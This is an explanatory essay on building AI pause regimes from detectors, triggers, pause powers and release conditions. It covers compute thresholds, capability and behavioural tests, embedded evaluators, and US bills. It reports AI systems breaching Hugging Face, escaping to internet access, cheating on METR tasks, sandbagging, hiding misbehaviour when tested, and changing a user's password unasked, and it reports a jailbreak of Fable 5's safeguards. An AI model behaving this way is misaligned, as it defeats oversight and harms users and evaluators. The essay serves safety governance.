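# Building AI safety regimes step by step from a working detection-and-pause system

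## What a detection-and-pause system is and where the idea came from

A detection-and-pause system is a procedure for stopping work on an AI model when there is evidence that the model may be dangerous, and resuming work once someone has shown that the danger is under control. It mainly applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time. An incremental safety regime starts with one working procedure, perhaps for a single risk, and extends it to more risks, stages of development, companies and countries.

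Suppose a developer has finished training a new model and plans to release it next month. Testers check whether the model could talk a novice through making a biological weapon. It performs well enough to cause concern, spotting mistakes in laboratory work about as reliably as a human expert. Before the test, the company had set a rule that it would not release a model with this ability without certain safeguards, so it pauses the release. Engineers train the model to refuse such requests and add a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens conversations and blocks dangerous ones. A separate team then spends weeks trying to get around both safeguards. When that team gives up, the company releases the model.

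### The four parts

The detector in this story is the weapons test, though an incident report or an outside evaluator can also supply the evidence. The trigger is the finding, fixed in advance, that sets off the pause. Someone must also have the power to pause, which means being able to stop the release, internal use or training and enforce the stop. The release condition is what the developer must show, and to whom, before work resumes.

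The mechanism works only if all four parts do. Without a trigger, even an excellent test could give a worrying result and the model would still be released on schedule. If each part worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole would work about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), and a perfect detector would raise that only to about 0.73. Real failures probably aren't independent. A company in a hurry has the same motive to weaken both its trigger and its release condition, so failures are likely to cluster when a valuable model is at stake.

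The closest real match to the biological example is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic launched in May 2025. It beat earlier models in internal tests at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic released it under protections called AI Safety Level 3. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, describe the threshold for these protections as a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic applied the protections because, as it later explained, it "could no longer confidently rule out" that kind of help, though it did not claim that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Because the safeguards arrived together with the model, the case provides evidence about detectors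 and triggers but little about the power to pause.

A fuller example of the cycle came in June 2026 and involved cyberattack risks. Anthropic released a model named Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it past its safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, tested both the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on June 30,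 and users regained access the next day.

The detector worked in this case, although it was another company's research team rather than a scheduled test. The power to pause also worked within hours, through an instrument that governments normally use to control exports. But the episode lacked a clear trigger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern", and the two sides argued over whether the finding justified a pause at all. Anthropic's tests suggested that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company is not a neutral judge of this, but its broader point that governments have no agreed standard for when to act holds whoever was right about Fable 5. The condition for lifting the suspension also seems to have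 been worked out while it was in force. Anthropic's account mentions two weeks of joint work with the government, but no standard set at the start.

The harm from a missing release condition can also be harder to see. Meta held back Muse, an AI agent that operates apps on a user's behalf, over safety concerns, then released it on September 8, 2026. *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's decision to pull the trigger on Meta's AI agent*, in The Indian Express, cites three unnamed people who said that Zuckerberg had declared Muse ready in August, despite the risks, because a small rival's agent was quickly becoming popular. Two of them said that his deputies knew of a recent test in which Muse changed a user's password without permission. Meta denies that the rival pushed it to release Muse and says that it delayed the agent for several months to get it right. Neither account includes a standard that Muse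 had to meet. If Meta had published one, outsiders could have checked whether Muse met it.

### How a model reaches the public, and who tests it

Developers first train a model on a large amount of text and code, mostly by having it predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This gives the model broad abilities that are hard to forecast. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines frontier models as those that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, whether or not anyone has found them yet. Developers then train the model further to make it a usable assistant and teach it to refuse some requests.

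The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff use the model, including for research on its successors. A model can do harm at this stage even if it has no customers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began inside an internal evaluation that used an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A rule that stopped only public releases would not have applied to that evaluation.

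Developers often release a model through a chatbot, or through an interface that lets other companies build the model into their products. In both cases the developer keeps the model on computers it controls and can switch it off. Some developers instead publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training, and no one can recall the copies, so a pause has to come before the weights are published.

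The developer's own teams usually test first. Many also bring in red-teamers, people whose job is to attack the safeguards. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes OpenAI's use of biology specialists for this. Governments test models through CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A new executive order also asks companies to give the federal government access to models 30 days before public release, according to Jacobs in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*. Before the Fable 5 launch, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. Three days after the launch, the government had Amazon's report. Some such failures are to be expected, since Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such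 bypasses. A detector that stops running on release day will therefore miss things, so Anderljung and colleagues want developers to repeat their risk assessments whenever significant new information about a released model emerges.

Releasing a model in stages is different from building a regime in stages. In a staged release, one model reaches more people in steps, and a developer can go from ten partners to a hundred million users without any change in the rules. Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, was released this way. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. After the June order, access returned first to a set of US organisations, with other domestic and foreign partners to follow. A regime grows in stages when its rules are extended, for example to a new kind of risk or to a company they did not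 cover before.

### Neighbouring proposals

One American bill contains several of the policies that people confuse with detection and pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it remains in committee. The House version, as described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, would halt development of systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and its safety rules. This pause is unconditional in that it would start when the law passed, whatever tests had found about any particular model, and end when the department was ready, whether or not the models were safe.

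The bill would also require companies to get a government licence before developing or distributing the models it covers, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains. Developers would have to satisfy the authority before starting work, whereas under detection and pause they can work until evidence triggers a pause, and only then do they have to prove anything. Licensing therefore depends less on the detector, which is an advantage when tests are poor, but it also burdens developers of harmless models. It faces a political obstacle in the United States, where Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released.

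The bill's permanent ban covers artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or can act to destroy or disempower humanity. A permanent ban has no release condition, so no quantity of safety evidence would reopen the work. (The proposed department could in addition order dangerous systems disconnected or disabled, and that does come close to a power to pause.)

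Disclosure laws can supply a detector with good information, but they can't stop anything on their own. Anderljung and colleagues treat reporting duties and whistleblower protection as ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and discuss enforcement powers and licences separately.

### From the six-month letter to if-then commitments

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories objected to an uncontrolled race to build larger systems, but they did not cite a test that any model had failed. The major laboratories carried on despite the letter.

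By that autumn several researchers were arguing for a conditional pause instead. Under one version, a developer would stop improving a model once standard tests showed that it had passed a set level of risk, with a margin for error, and would continue only after producing enough evidence that the harm would not follow. The tests might measure whether a model can copy itself and keep running without human help, with the threshold set at completing 80% of the component tasks with 80% reliability. Supporters argued that a later pause gives safety researchers more capable models to study. They also expected it to be easier to accept politically, because most people can agree that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and a future threshold takes away nothing that companies already have. They admitted that a blanket pause is simpler to explain and harder to game. They also took seriously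 two objections to either sort of pause, that progress might leap once it ended and that less careful rivals might catch up while it lasted.

Companies put the idea in writing as responsible scaling policies, in which a developer states what level of capability its present protections can handle and when it would stop deploying or scaling up until they improve. Anthropic adopted one in 2023. Defenders called these policies "pauses done right", reasoning that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition for ending it in mind and may as well write it down. They acknowledged that nobody yet knew what evidence would prove that a model capable of seizing control from people was safe. Critics answered that a company that pauses itself still faces the pressure that made it race, which pushes it not to stop and to restart early. They wanted outside bodies to judge the evidence, with no presumption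 that the pause would end. If the unnamed sources on Muse are right, that is roughly what happened at Meta.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop these ideas, set out their general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has capability X must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment or development as necessary to achieve this. In his main example, X is a tripwire capability, the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer with such a model may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even keep it. Because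 tests are imprecise, Karnofsky allowed for a buffer, so the commitment takes effect when a model seems close to the tripwire.

The idea appealed partly because people who expected the danger within a year and people who never expected it could sign the same text. For the doubters, signing would mean little more than running tests. Karnofsky thought the best models of 2024 probably lacked the ability in his example. In 2025, Anthropic stopped being confident that its own models lacked it.

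The question became practical in 2026 because pauses began to happen. One was the order on Fable 5. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports another: OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and resumed on October 1. By late November, an AI Kill Switch Act was before Congress that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful systems slowed down or shut down. Broadband Breakfast reported that its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends.

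## Detecting a dangerous system

Five kinds of evidence can suggest that a model is dangerous: the amount of computing used to train it, tests of its abilities, tests of its behaviour, incident reports, and the findings of outsiders who work inside the company. They become available at different times. A developer knows the amount of computing before training starts, but an incident report may arrive months after release.

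### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of data would therefore take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. This is just under 10²⁵, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Developers of models above the threshold have to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents.

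Training compute gives the earliest signal of any detector, because a developer must plan the training run and secure the chips in advance. A regulator can also check the figure without knowing anything about biology or hacking. But compute doesn't directly measure danger. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, and a small model trained on a larger model's answers can pick up much of its skill. A finished model may also do better when given more time to reason, which doesn't change its training compute. A compute threshold also flags every large model, including harmless ones, so it is more useful for deciding which models to test than which to pause.

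Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, tries to make compute a better measure of danger by multiplying it by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model can act and one for how many systems and users it can reach. A model with the most autonomy and reach in the industry scores its full compute, while a model that used the same compute but gets 0.5 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach scores a twentieth of that. Under this formula alone, a very capable model in a sealed test environment would score close to zero until someone connected it to something, because it has almost no reach. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach value for highly capable models and would recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes. The proposal has not been tested.

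### Capability tests, tripwires and limit evaluations

Capability tests measure what a model can do when testers try to get the most out of it. Developers can run them on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and again before internal use and before release. The decision to pause depends on whether the results come close to a tripwire.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) sets out three criteria for choosing a tripwire capability. The capability should offer a plausible route to disaster, with either a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. It should need precautions that are hard to put in place, because developers can adopt easy ones straight away without a tripwire. It should also be something that might arrive fairly soon. Skill at fraud could fail the damage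 criterion, since banks would probably improve their defences after the early cases and prevent catastrophic losses.

Karnofsky settled on six candidates. Two involve chemical and biological weapons: helping a non-expert make and release one, and helping a moderately resourced state deploy far more damaging ones. Two more involve cyberattacks. The last two are making professional persuasion much cheaper and automating or greatly speeding up AI research.

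Most tests demand much less ability than the tripwires they are meant to check. For example, answering exam questions about pathogens is much easier than guiding an amateur through months of laboratory work. Easy tests can still be reassuring, because a model that fails the exam would surely fail in the laboratory, but a pass is little evidence either way. Karnofsky therefore wanted developers to define limit evaluations (or "limit evals"), the hardest tests of an ability that anyone could practically run. In one example, the model has to guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task that is as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability in the real world, but no harder test would be available to show this, so Karnofsky thought developers should act as though it may well have the ability. Limit evaluations are slow and expensive, but they also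 help developers design cheaper tests. If a model fails a task that is clearly required for passing the limit evaluation, that is good evidence that it is below the tripwire.

Tests of autonomous research have already reached the point that Karnofsky was worried about. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very low risk from automating research because it could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. But Opus 4.6 had already scored about as high as most of Anthropic's autonomy tests could measure. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The staff may well have been right, and they knew the work better than any test designer. Still, a survey of 16 employees at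 the company that wants to use the model is weak evidence for deciding whether a trigger has been met.

A tripwire has to be far enough below the dangerous level to allow for abilities that testers failed to draw out and for a stronger next checkpoint. Suppose experts put the dangerous level at 60 on some test. If the test can understate ability by 10 points and models gain up to 5 points between tests, the tripwire should be at 45. A developer that needs several months to build safeguards would have to set it lower still. With this margin, the developer will sometimes pause a model that isn't dangerous, such as one whose true score is 46.

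The size of the margin should depend on how wrong a test can be, and tests can sometimes be very wrong. METR measures autonomy with a time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some of the tasks. They were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. A regime with a trigger at 100 hours would have called a pause only under the scoring rule that gave the highest value.

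UK AISI's hacking tests come closer to limit evaluations. They use cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had managed before. In May it reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished the attack more often. A test result therefore applies only to the checkpoint tested and can go out of date within weeks. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results show that a model can carry out a long attack, but not how well it would do against a well-defended company.

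### Tests of behaviour

Behavioural tests measure how inclined a model is to do the dangerous things it is capable of. It may never try them, or may try them without anyone asking. Testers put the model in a situation where it could lie, cheat or disable its own monitoring, and count how often it does. As with capability tests, developers can run these tests on any checkpoint, although early checkpoints may behave differently from the finished model.

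The main difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, worked with OpenAI on a study published in September 2025. During an experimental training run, the rate at which the model showed evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found causal evidence that models misbehave covertly less often when they think someone is testing them.

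Suppose a hypothetical model misbehaves 10% of the time when it believes a situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 20.6% of runs, testers will measure a rate of about 7.9%, which is too low but still alarming. If it suspects a test in 90% of runs, they will measure 1%. The level of awareness in 2025 was perhaps tolerable, but the upward trend was not. The distortion could be larger than measured awareness suggests, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

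Capability tests have a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Mehta cites 2024 research in which frontier models could do this on tests they recognised. An unexpectedly poor score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers did a bad job or that the model held back.

Testers can respond by making tests more realistic, or by looking at evidence that is harder for the model to shape. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and investigators can search this text for signs of a plan. They can also study how training changes the model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI in which models, as training went on, increasingly put what the grader seemed to reward ahead of the user's instructions. Someone who tests only the finished model would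 see the result but not the trend. Outsiders usually can't see training records, which is one reason evaluators want to work inside companies.

### Incident reports

Incident reports describe what a model did outside a planned test of that behaviour. They can come from internal use as well as from customers, so they may arrive before public release, but always after someone has run the model. An incident is strong evidence of what a model can do, because once a model has broken into another company's systems, nobody needs to argue about whether it could.

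An incident can reveal a bad inclination before a model is capable enough to do catastrophic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, interprets the Hugging Face breach this way. He concedes that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but much more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The forecast is speculative, but the inference about inclination doesn't depend on it.

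Incident reports omit cases that nobody notices or that people choose not to disclose. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that the Hugging Face disclosure prompted a wave of admissions about similar behaviour, which suggests that companies had kept earlier cases quiet or had not looked for them. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That total will depend on what counts as an incident. A regime would need to settle this definition early, because a trigger such as "three serious incidents in a quarter" is useless if the company decides which incidents are serious.

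Mehta proposes that company testers, contractors and independent researchers report dangerous abilities, signs of lost control, thefts of models and hidden flaws in training to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would rank the reports by severity and send each to a standing group of specialists, who would already have a plan for actions such as cutting off a model's network access. Other companies could also learn from a report about one model, because a trick for getting past its safeguards may work on their models too. Neither CAISI nor the bureau that handles US export controls can currently require companies to report such incidents, and Mehta suggests starting with a voluntary pilot.

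For some dangers, such as biological attacks, the first serious incident would be the catastrophe itself. A regime has to detect these dangers mainly from reports of near misses and attempted misuse.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to an AI company. Amodei made embedding evaluators the first step of his September 2026 plan to slow AI development, and said that Anthropic would do it whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check that the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison slightly overstates the evaluators' authority, since bank supervisors work for a regulator with legal powers, while embedded evaluators have so far been there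 at the company's invitation.

Before this, outsiders often got access only to the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. First, some of the worst risks may arise while the company is still using the model internally, when a misaligned model might try to corrupt the training of its successor. Second, the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every running copy of the model. Third, a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness. An evaluator who stays inside the company can in principle address all three by examining early checkpoints, the monitoring, and records of how the model behaved during ordinary work.

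METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies to see whether AI agents inside them could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR planned to repeat the assessment at intervals, whether or not anyone was about to release a model. It sorted the evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed), while standard capability tests cover only the means.

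Anthropic's current arrangement for outside evaluators goes further than any other for which details are public. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October 2026 six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted content. This is the top of three tiers. Evaluators in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's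 *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that outsiders need to see the evidence because the company can't publish the parts that would help malicious actors or are commercially sensitive.

OpenAI has been more restrictive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's offer, and on November 16 the company announced pilots with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control, and check whether anyone would notice if they did.
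- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) so far.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training runs.

These are sensible things to examine, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says outright that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on any request for further access. Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. It can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the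 unredacted report. Transluce takes no payment beyond its computing and office costs.

HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standard for embedded evaluation exists yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Zvi welcomed the pilots but noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main job in Amodei's proposal. For a pause regime, this is probably the most important omission, because a trigger written into company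 policy works only if someone outside can tell when the company has ignored it.

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic illustrates what deeper access can uncover. Anthropic arranged this project separately from the embedded team, but METR had access to test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have argued that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, an argument that the unreleased models made untenable.

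The same report shows two limits of the method. First, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including an analysis of what might slow progress down. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, though it also suits the company's interests. Second, evaluators can only report what they find. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought her colleagues' findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own scaling policy, but it was still up to Anthropic to decide whether it had and what should follow.

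More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter meant to protect evaluators' independence. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company they evaluate, and no payment that depends on their findings. They also want several evaluator organisations in each company, all free to say where they disagree. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and an organisation that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

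### False alarms and missed dangers

Every detector misses some dangerous models and flags some harmless ones, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. Suppose developers build 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average, it catches 4 dangerous models, misses 1, and flags 9.5 harmless ones. Only about 30% of the flagged models are dangerous, even though the test classifies most models correctly. A stricter test catches 95% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 30% of the others.

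| | Usual test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 4 | 4.75 |
| Harmless models flagged | 9.5 | 28.5 |
| All models flagged | 13.5 | 33.25 |
| Share of flagged models that are dangerous | about 30% | about 14% |
| Dangerous models missed | 1 | 0.25 |

The stricter test catches 0.75 more dangerous models but raises 19 more false alarms, or about 25 for each extra catch. It is therefore worth using if missing a dangerous model does more than about 25 times as much harm as pausing a harmless one. A model that could help someone start a pandemic seems to meet that standard easily, but one that might make online scams slightly cheaper probably doesn't.

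This calculation also leaves out political opposition. Under the stricter test, about six in seven pauses would be unnecessary, and companies will cite every one of them to argue against the regime. Regulators can reduce this opposition by first responding to a flag with a short delay for a limit evaluation, then imposing a longer pause only if the model passes. The balance also changes as models improve. If 20 of the 100 models were dangerous, the usual test would flag 24, and two thirds of those would be dangerous.

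### Whether imperfect detectors can carry a regime

Critics can make a strong case that the tests are too weak to support such a regime. One widely used measure of autonomy produced results that differed by a factor of 24, a major developer resorted to a staff survey, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If tests can't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, a regime built on them will pause safe models and, worse, clear dangerous ones. Requiring a licence before training, or capping training compute, would then be safer. This argument holds only if the errors are too large for any safety margin that developers would tolerate, and if different detectors fail on the same models.

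The reply is that several mediocre detectors and a safety margin are enough. Two tests like the usual one above could be combined by flagging a model if either test flags it. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 96% of dangerous models (1 − 0.2²) and wrongly flags 19% of the others (1 − 0.9²), which is better than the stricter test on both counts. Mehta proposes a more elaborate version, based on the rules that make banks hold more capital when they take more risk. It combines the adjusted compute score with a measure of how consistently the model behaves under attack and the number of hours of expert testing. The hours count for less when testers have poor access. For example, 1,000 hours by independent experts who can only send the model queries might count as 200 hours with full access to its weights. A model that does badly on these measures would face tighter controls and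 more audits, and a single alarming test result could tighten them immediately. Mehta admits that the numbers used to adjust for access are placeholders, so the scheme shows how one might combine weak evidence but not that the combination works.

This reply depends on the errors being at least partly independent. Two behavioural tests will often fail together, because a model that recognises one as a test may well recognise the other. If they always failed on the same models, the second would catch nothing that the first missed. Detectors of different kinds should fail together less often. A model can't change its training compute by behaving well, and an evaluator who reads old training records may find things the model did before it learned to recognise tests. But a company can also cause several detectors to fail at once, since it may run the tests, file the incident reports and redact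 the evaluators' findings. The margin must also be large enough, which requires some idea of how wrong the tests can be.

These conditions look easier to meet for biological weapons than for loss of control. For weapons, testers can at least describe a limit evaluation and estimate the test's error by comparing the model's advice with that of human experts. Tests for loss of control depend much more on the model not knowing it is being tested, and nobody has a good estimate of how much a model's awareness of being tested distorts the results.

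## What a pause stops and who can order it

A pause stops named activities until the developer meets a release condition. Whoever writes the rule must decide which activities stop, who can order the stop, how long it lasts, and what happens if the authority does nothing. The executive branch's June order on Fable 5, for example, ended public access to the model and lasted 18 days. If the government had done nothing more, access would have stayed off. Under most of the bills now before Congress, by contrast, a model stays available unless an official acts.

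### Which activities stop

An authority can block a model's public release, its internal deployment or its further training, or it can shut down copies that are already running. Blocking a release is the mildest option, because nobody outside the company relies on the model yet. Shutting down running copies takes a service away from customers, and it only works if someone has built a way to do it. The AI Kill Switch Act would therefore require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to suspend or shut them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

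Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose a broader stop in *Coordinated pausing*. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop training and releasing that model and similar ones. The developer would also restrict access to similar models already on the market and stop publishing related research, so that others could not quickly copy the result. They leave open how to measure similarity, which is a serious gap because a company could carry on with a nearly identical model under a new name.

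The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, offers one way to fill the gap by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers over frontier models. Unless otherwise specified, an order naming a model would also cover any model made by modifying its weights and any later model trained largely on its outputs.

A drawback of banning all training is that repairs usually require it. Alaga and Schuett list fine-tuning among the activities to pause, but they also expect developers to use it during the pause to make the model safer. They presumably mean to stop only training that makes the model more capable. An order would have to specify which training runs may continue, and someone would have to check them. The FRONTIER Act allows for this, since an order could apply to particular people or purposes, or only while certain safeguards are missing. For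 instance, the Secretary could ban all internal use except by a safety team working on an isolated network.

### Models with published weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, an order can do little more than make the developer stop hosting the model and hold back the next one. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. Someone who has already downloaded the weights and works independently of them doesn't seem to belong to any of these groups.

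Alaga and Schuett think that publishing less advanced models is often valuable, but they conclude that developers who join their scheme should not publish the weights of frontier models and should instead offer them through an interface the developers can close. This would keep a pause workable, but it would also exclude every company whose business depends on open weights, and those companies' models are the hardest to withdraw.

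A less drastic approach is to treat publication of the weights as a separate decision with its own review. The FRONTIER Act lists it among the changes to a model that can require a new risk assessment. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, counts an open-source release as deployment, so the developer would have to join a federal testing programme first. Both rules apply before publication, when the release can still be stopped.

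### Models used only inside the company

A model in internal use is technically the easiest to pause, because the developer controls every copy. But the law may not cover it, and the authority may not know it exists.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a dangerous model for its own research indefinitely without triggering the bill's ban. MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, praises the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) but calls this gap a missed opportunity. It would like developers to disclose information before training begins and before internal use. The American advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations similarly asked Senate leaders in September 2026 for more examination of models before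 both internal and external deployment.

The FRONTIER Act covers internal use. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill posted on the forum LessWrong, considers this important because the most capable models at any moment are the ones running inside the companies. But it also explains why the Secretary might never hear of them. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including a loss of control that harmed nobody, but officials could not demand documents or testimony beyond what a developer volunteered. Independent assessors would have to refer imminent dangers to the government, but only the largest developers, roughly five companies, would have to hire them. At any other company, an internal model could fall within the Secretary's power without the Secretary knowing about it. Embedded evaluators could help if their contracts let them tell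 the government what they find.

### How several developers could pause together

A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to build the same thing. Alaga and Schuett try to solve this with a scheme of five steps:

1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
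4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once a set safety threshold has been reached.

Step 3 depends on how rivals learn of the failure. The developer could tell them directly, announce the failure publicly, or inform a third party that passes the message on. A direct message is quick, but it puts competitors in private contact about their product plans. With a public announcement, developers who have no intention of pausing also learn that the dangerous ability is achievable. A third party can limit the message to what the other companies need to identify their own similar models.

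The paper describes four versions of the scheme. In the voluntary version, developers publish their test results, and public pressure is meant to make them pause if a model fails. This version can start immediately and is easy to adapt, but companies can design or run the tests so that their own models pass. In the next version, developers sign a contract with penalties for anyone who doesn't pause. The contract makes the promise binding, but a rich company could pay the penalty and carry on. Alaga and Schuett doubted that developers would sign one.

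They think more highly of a mutual auditor, a single organisation that tests everyone's models, tells the other developers when one fails, and decides when they may all resume. Everyone then faces the same tests and thresholds, but developers may hesitate to give one auditor so much power over their revenue. Several auditors would spread the power, but it would be harder to agree on what counts as a failure, and a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up. In the last version, the law requires testing and pausing, and a regulator alerts the other developers and decides when work may resume.

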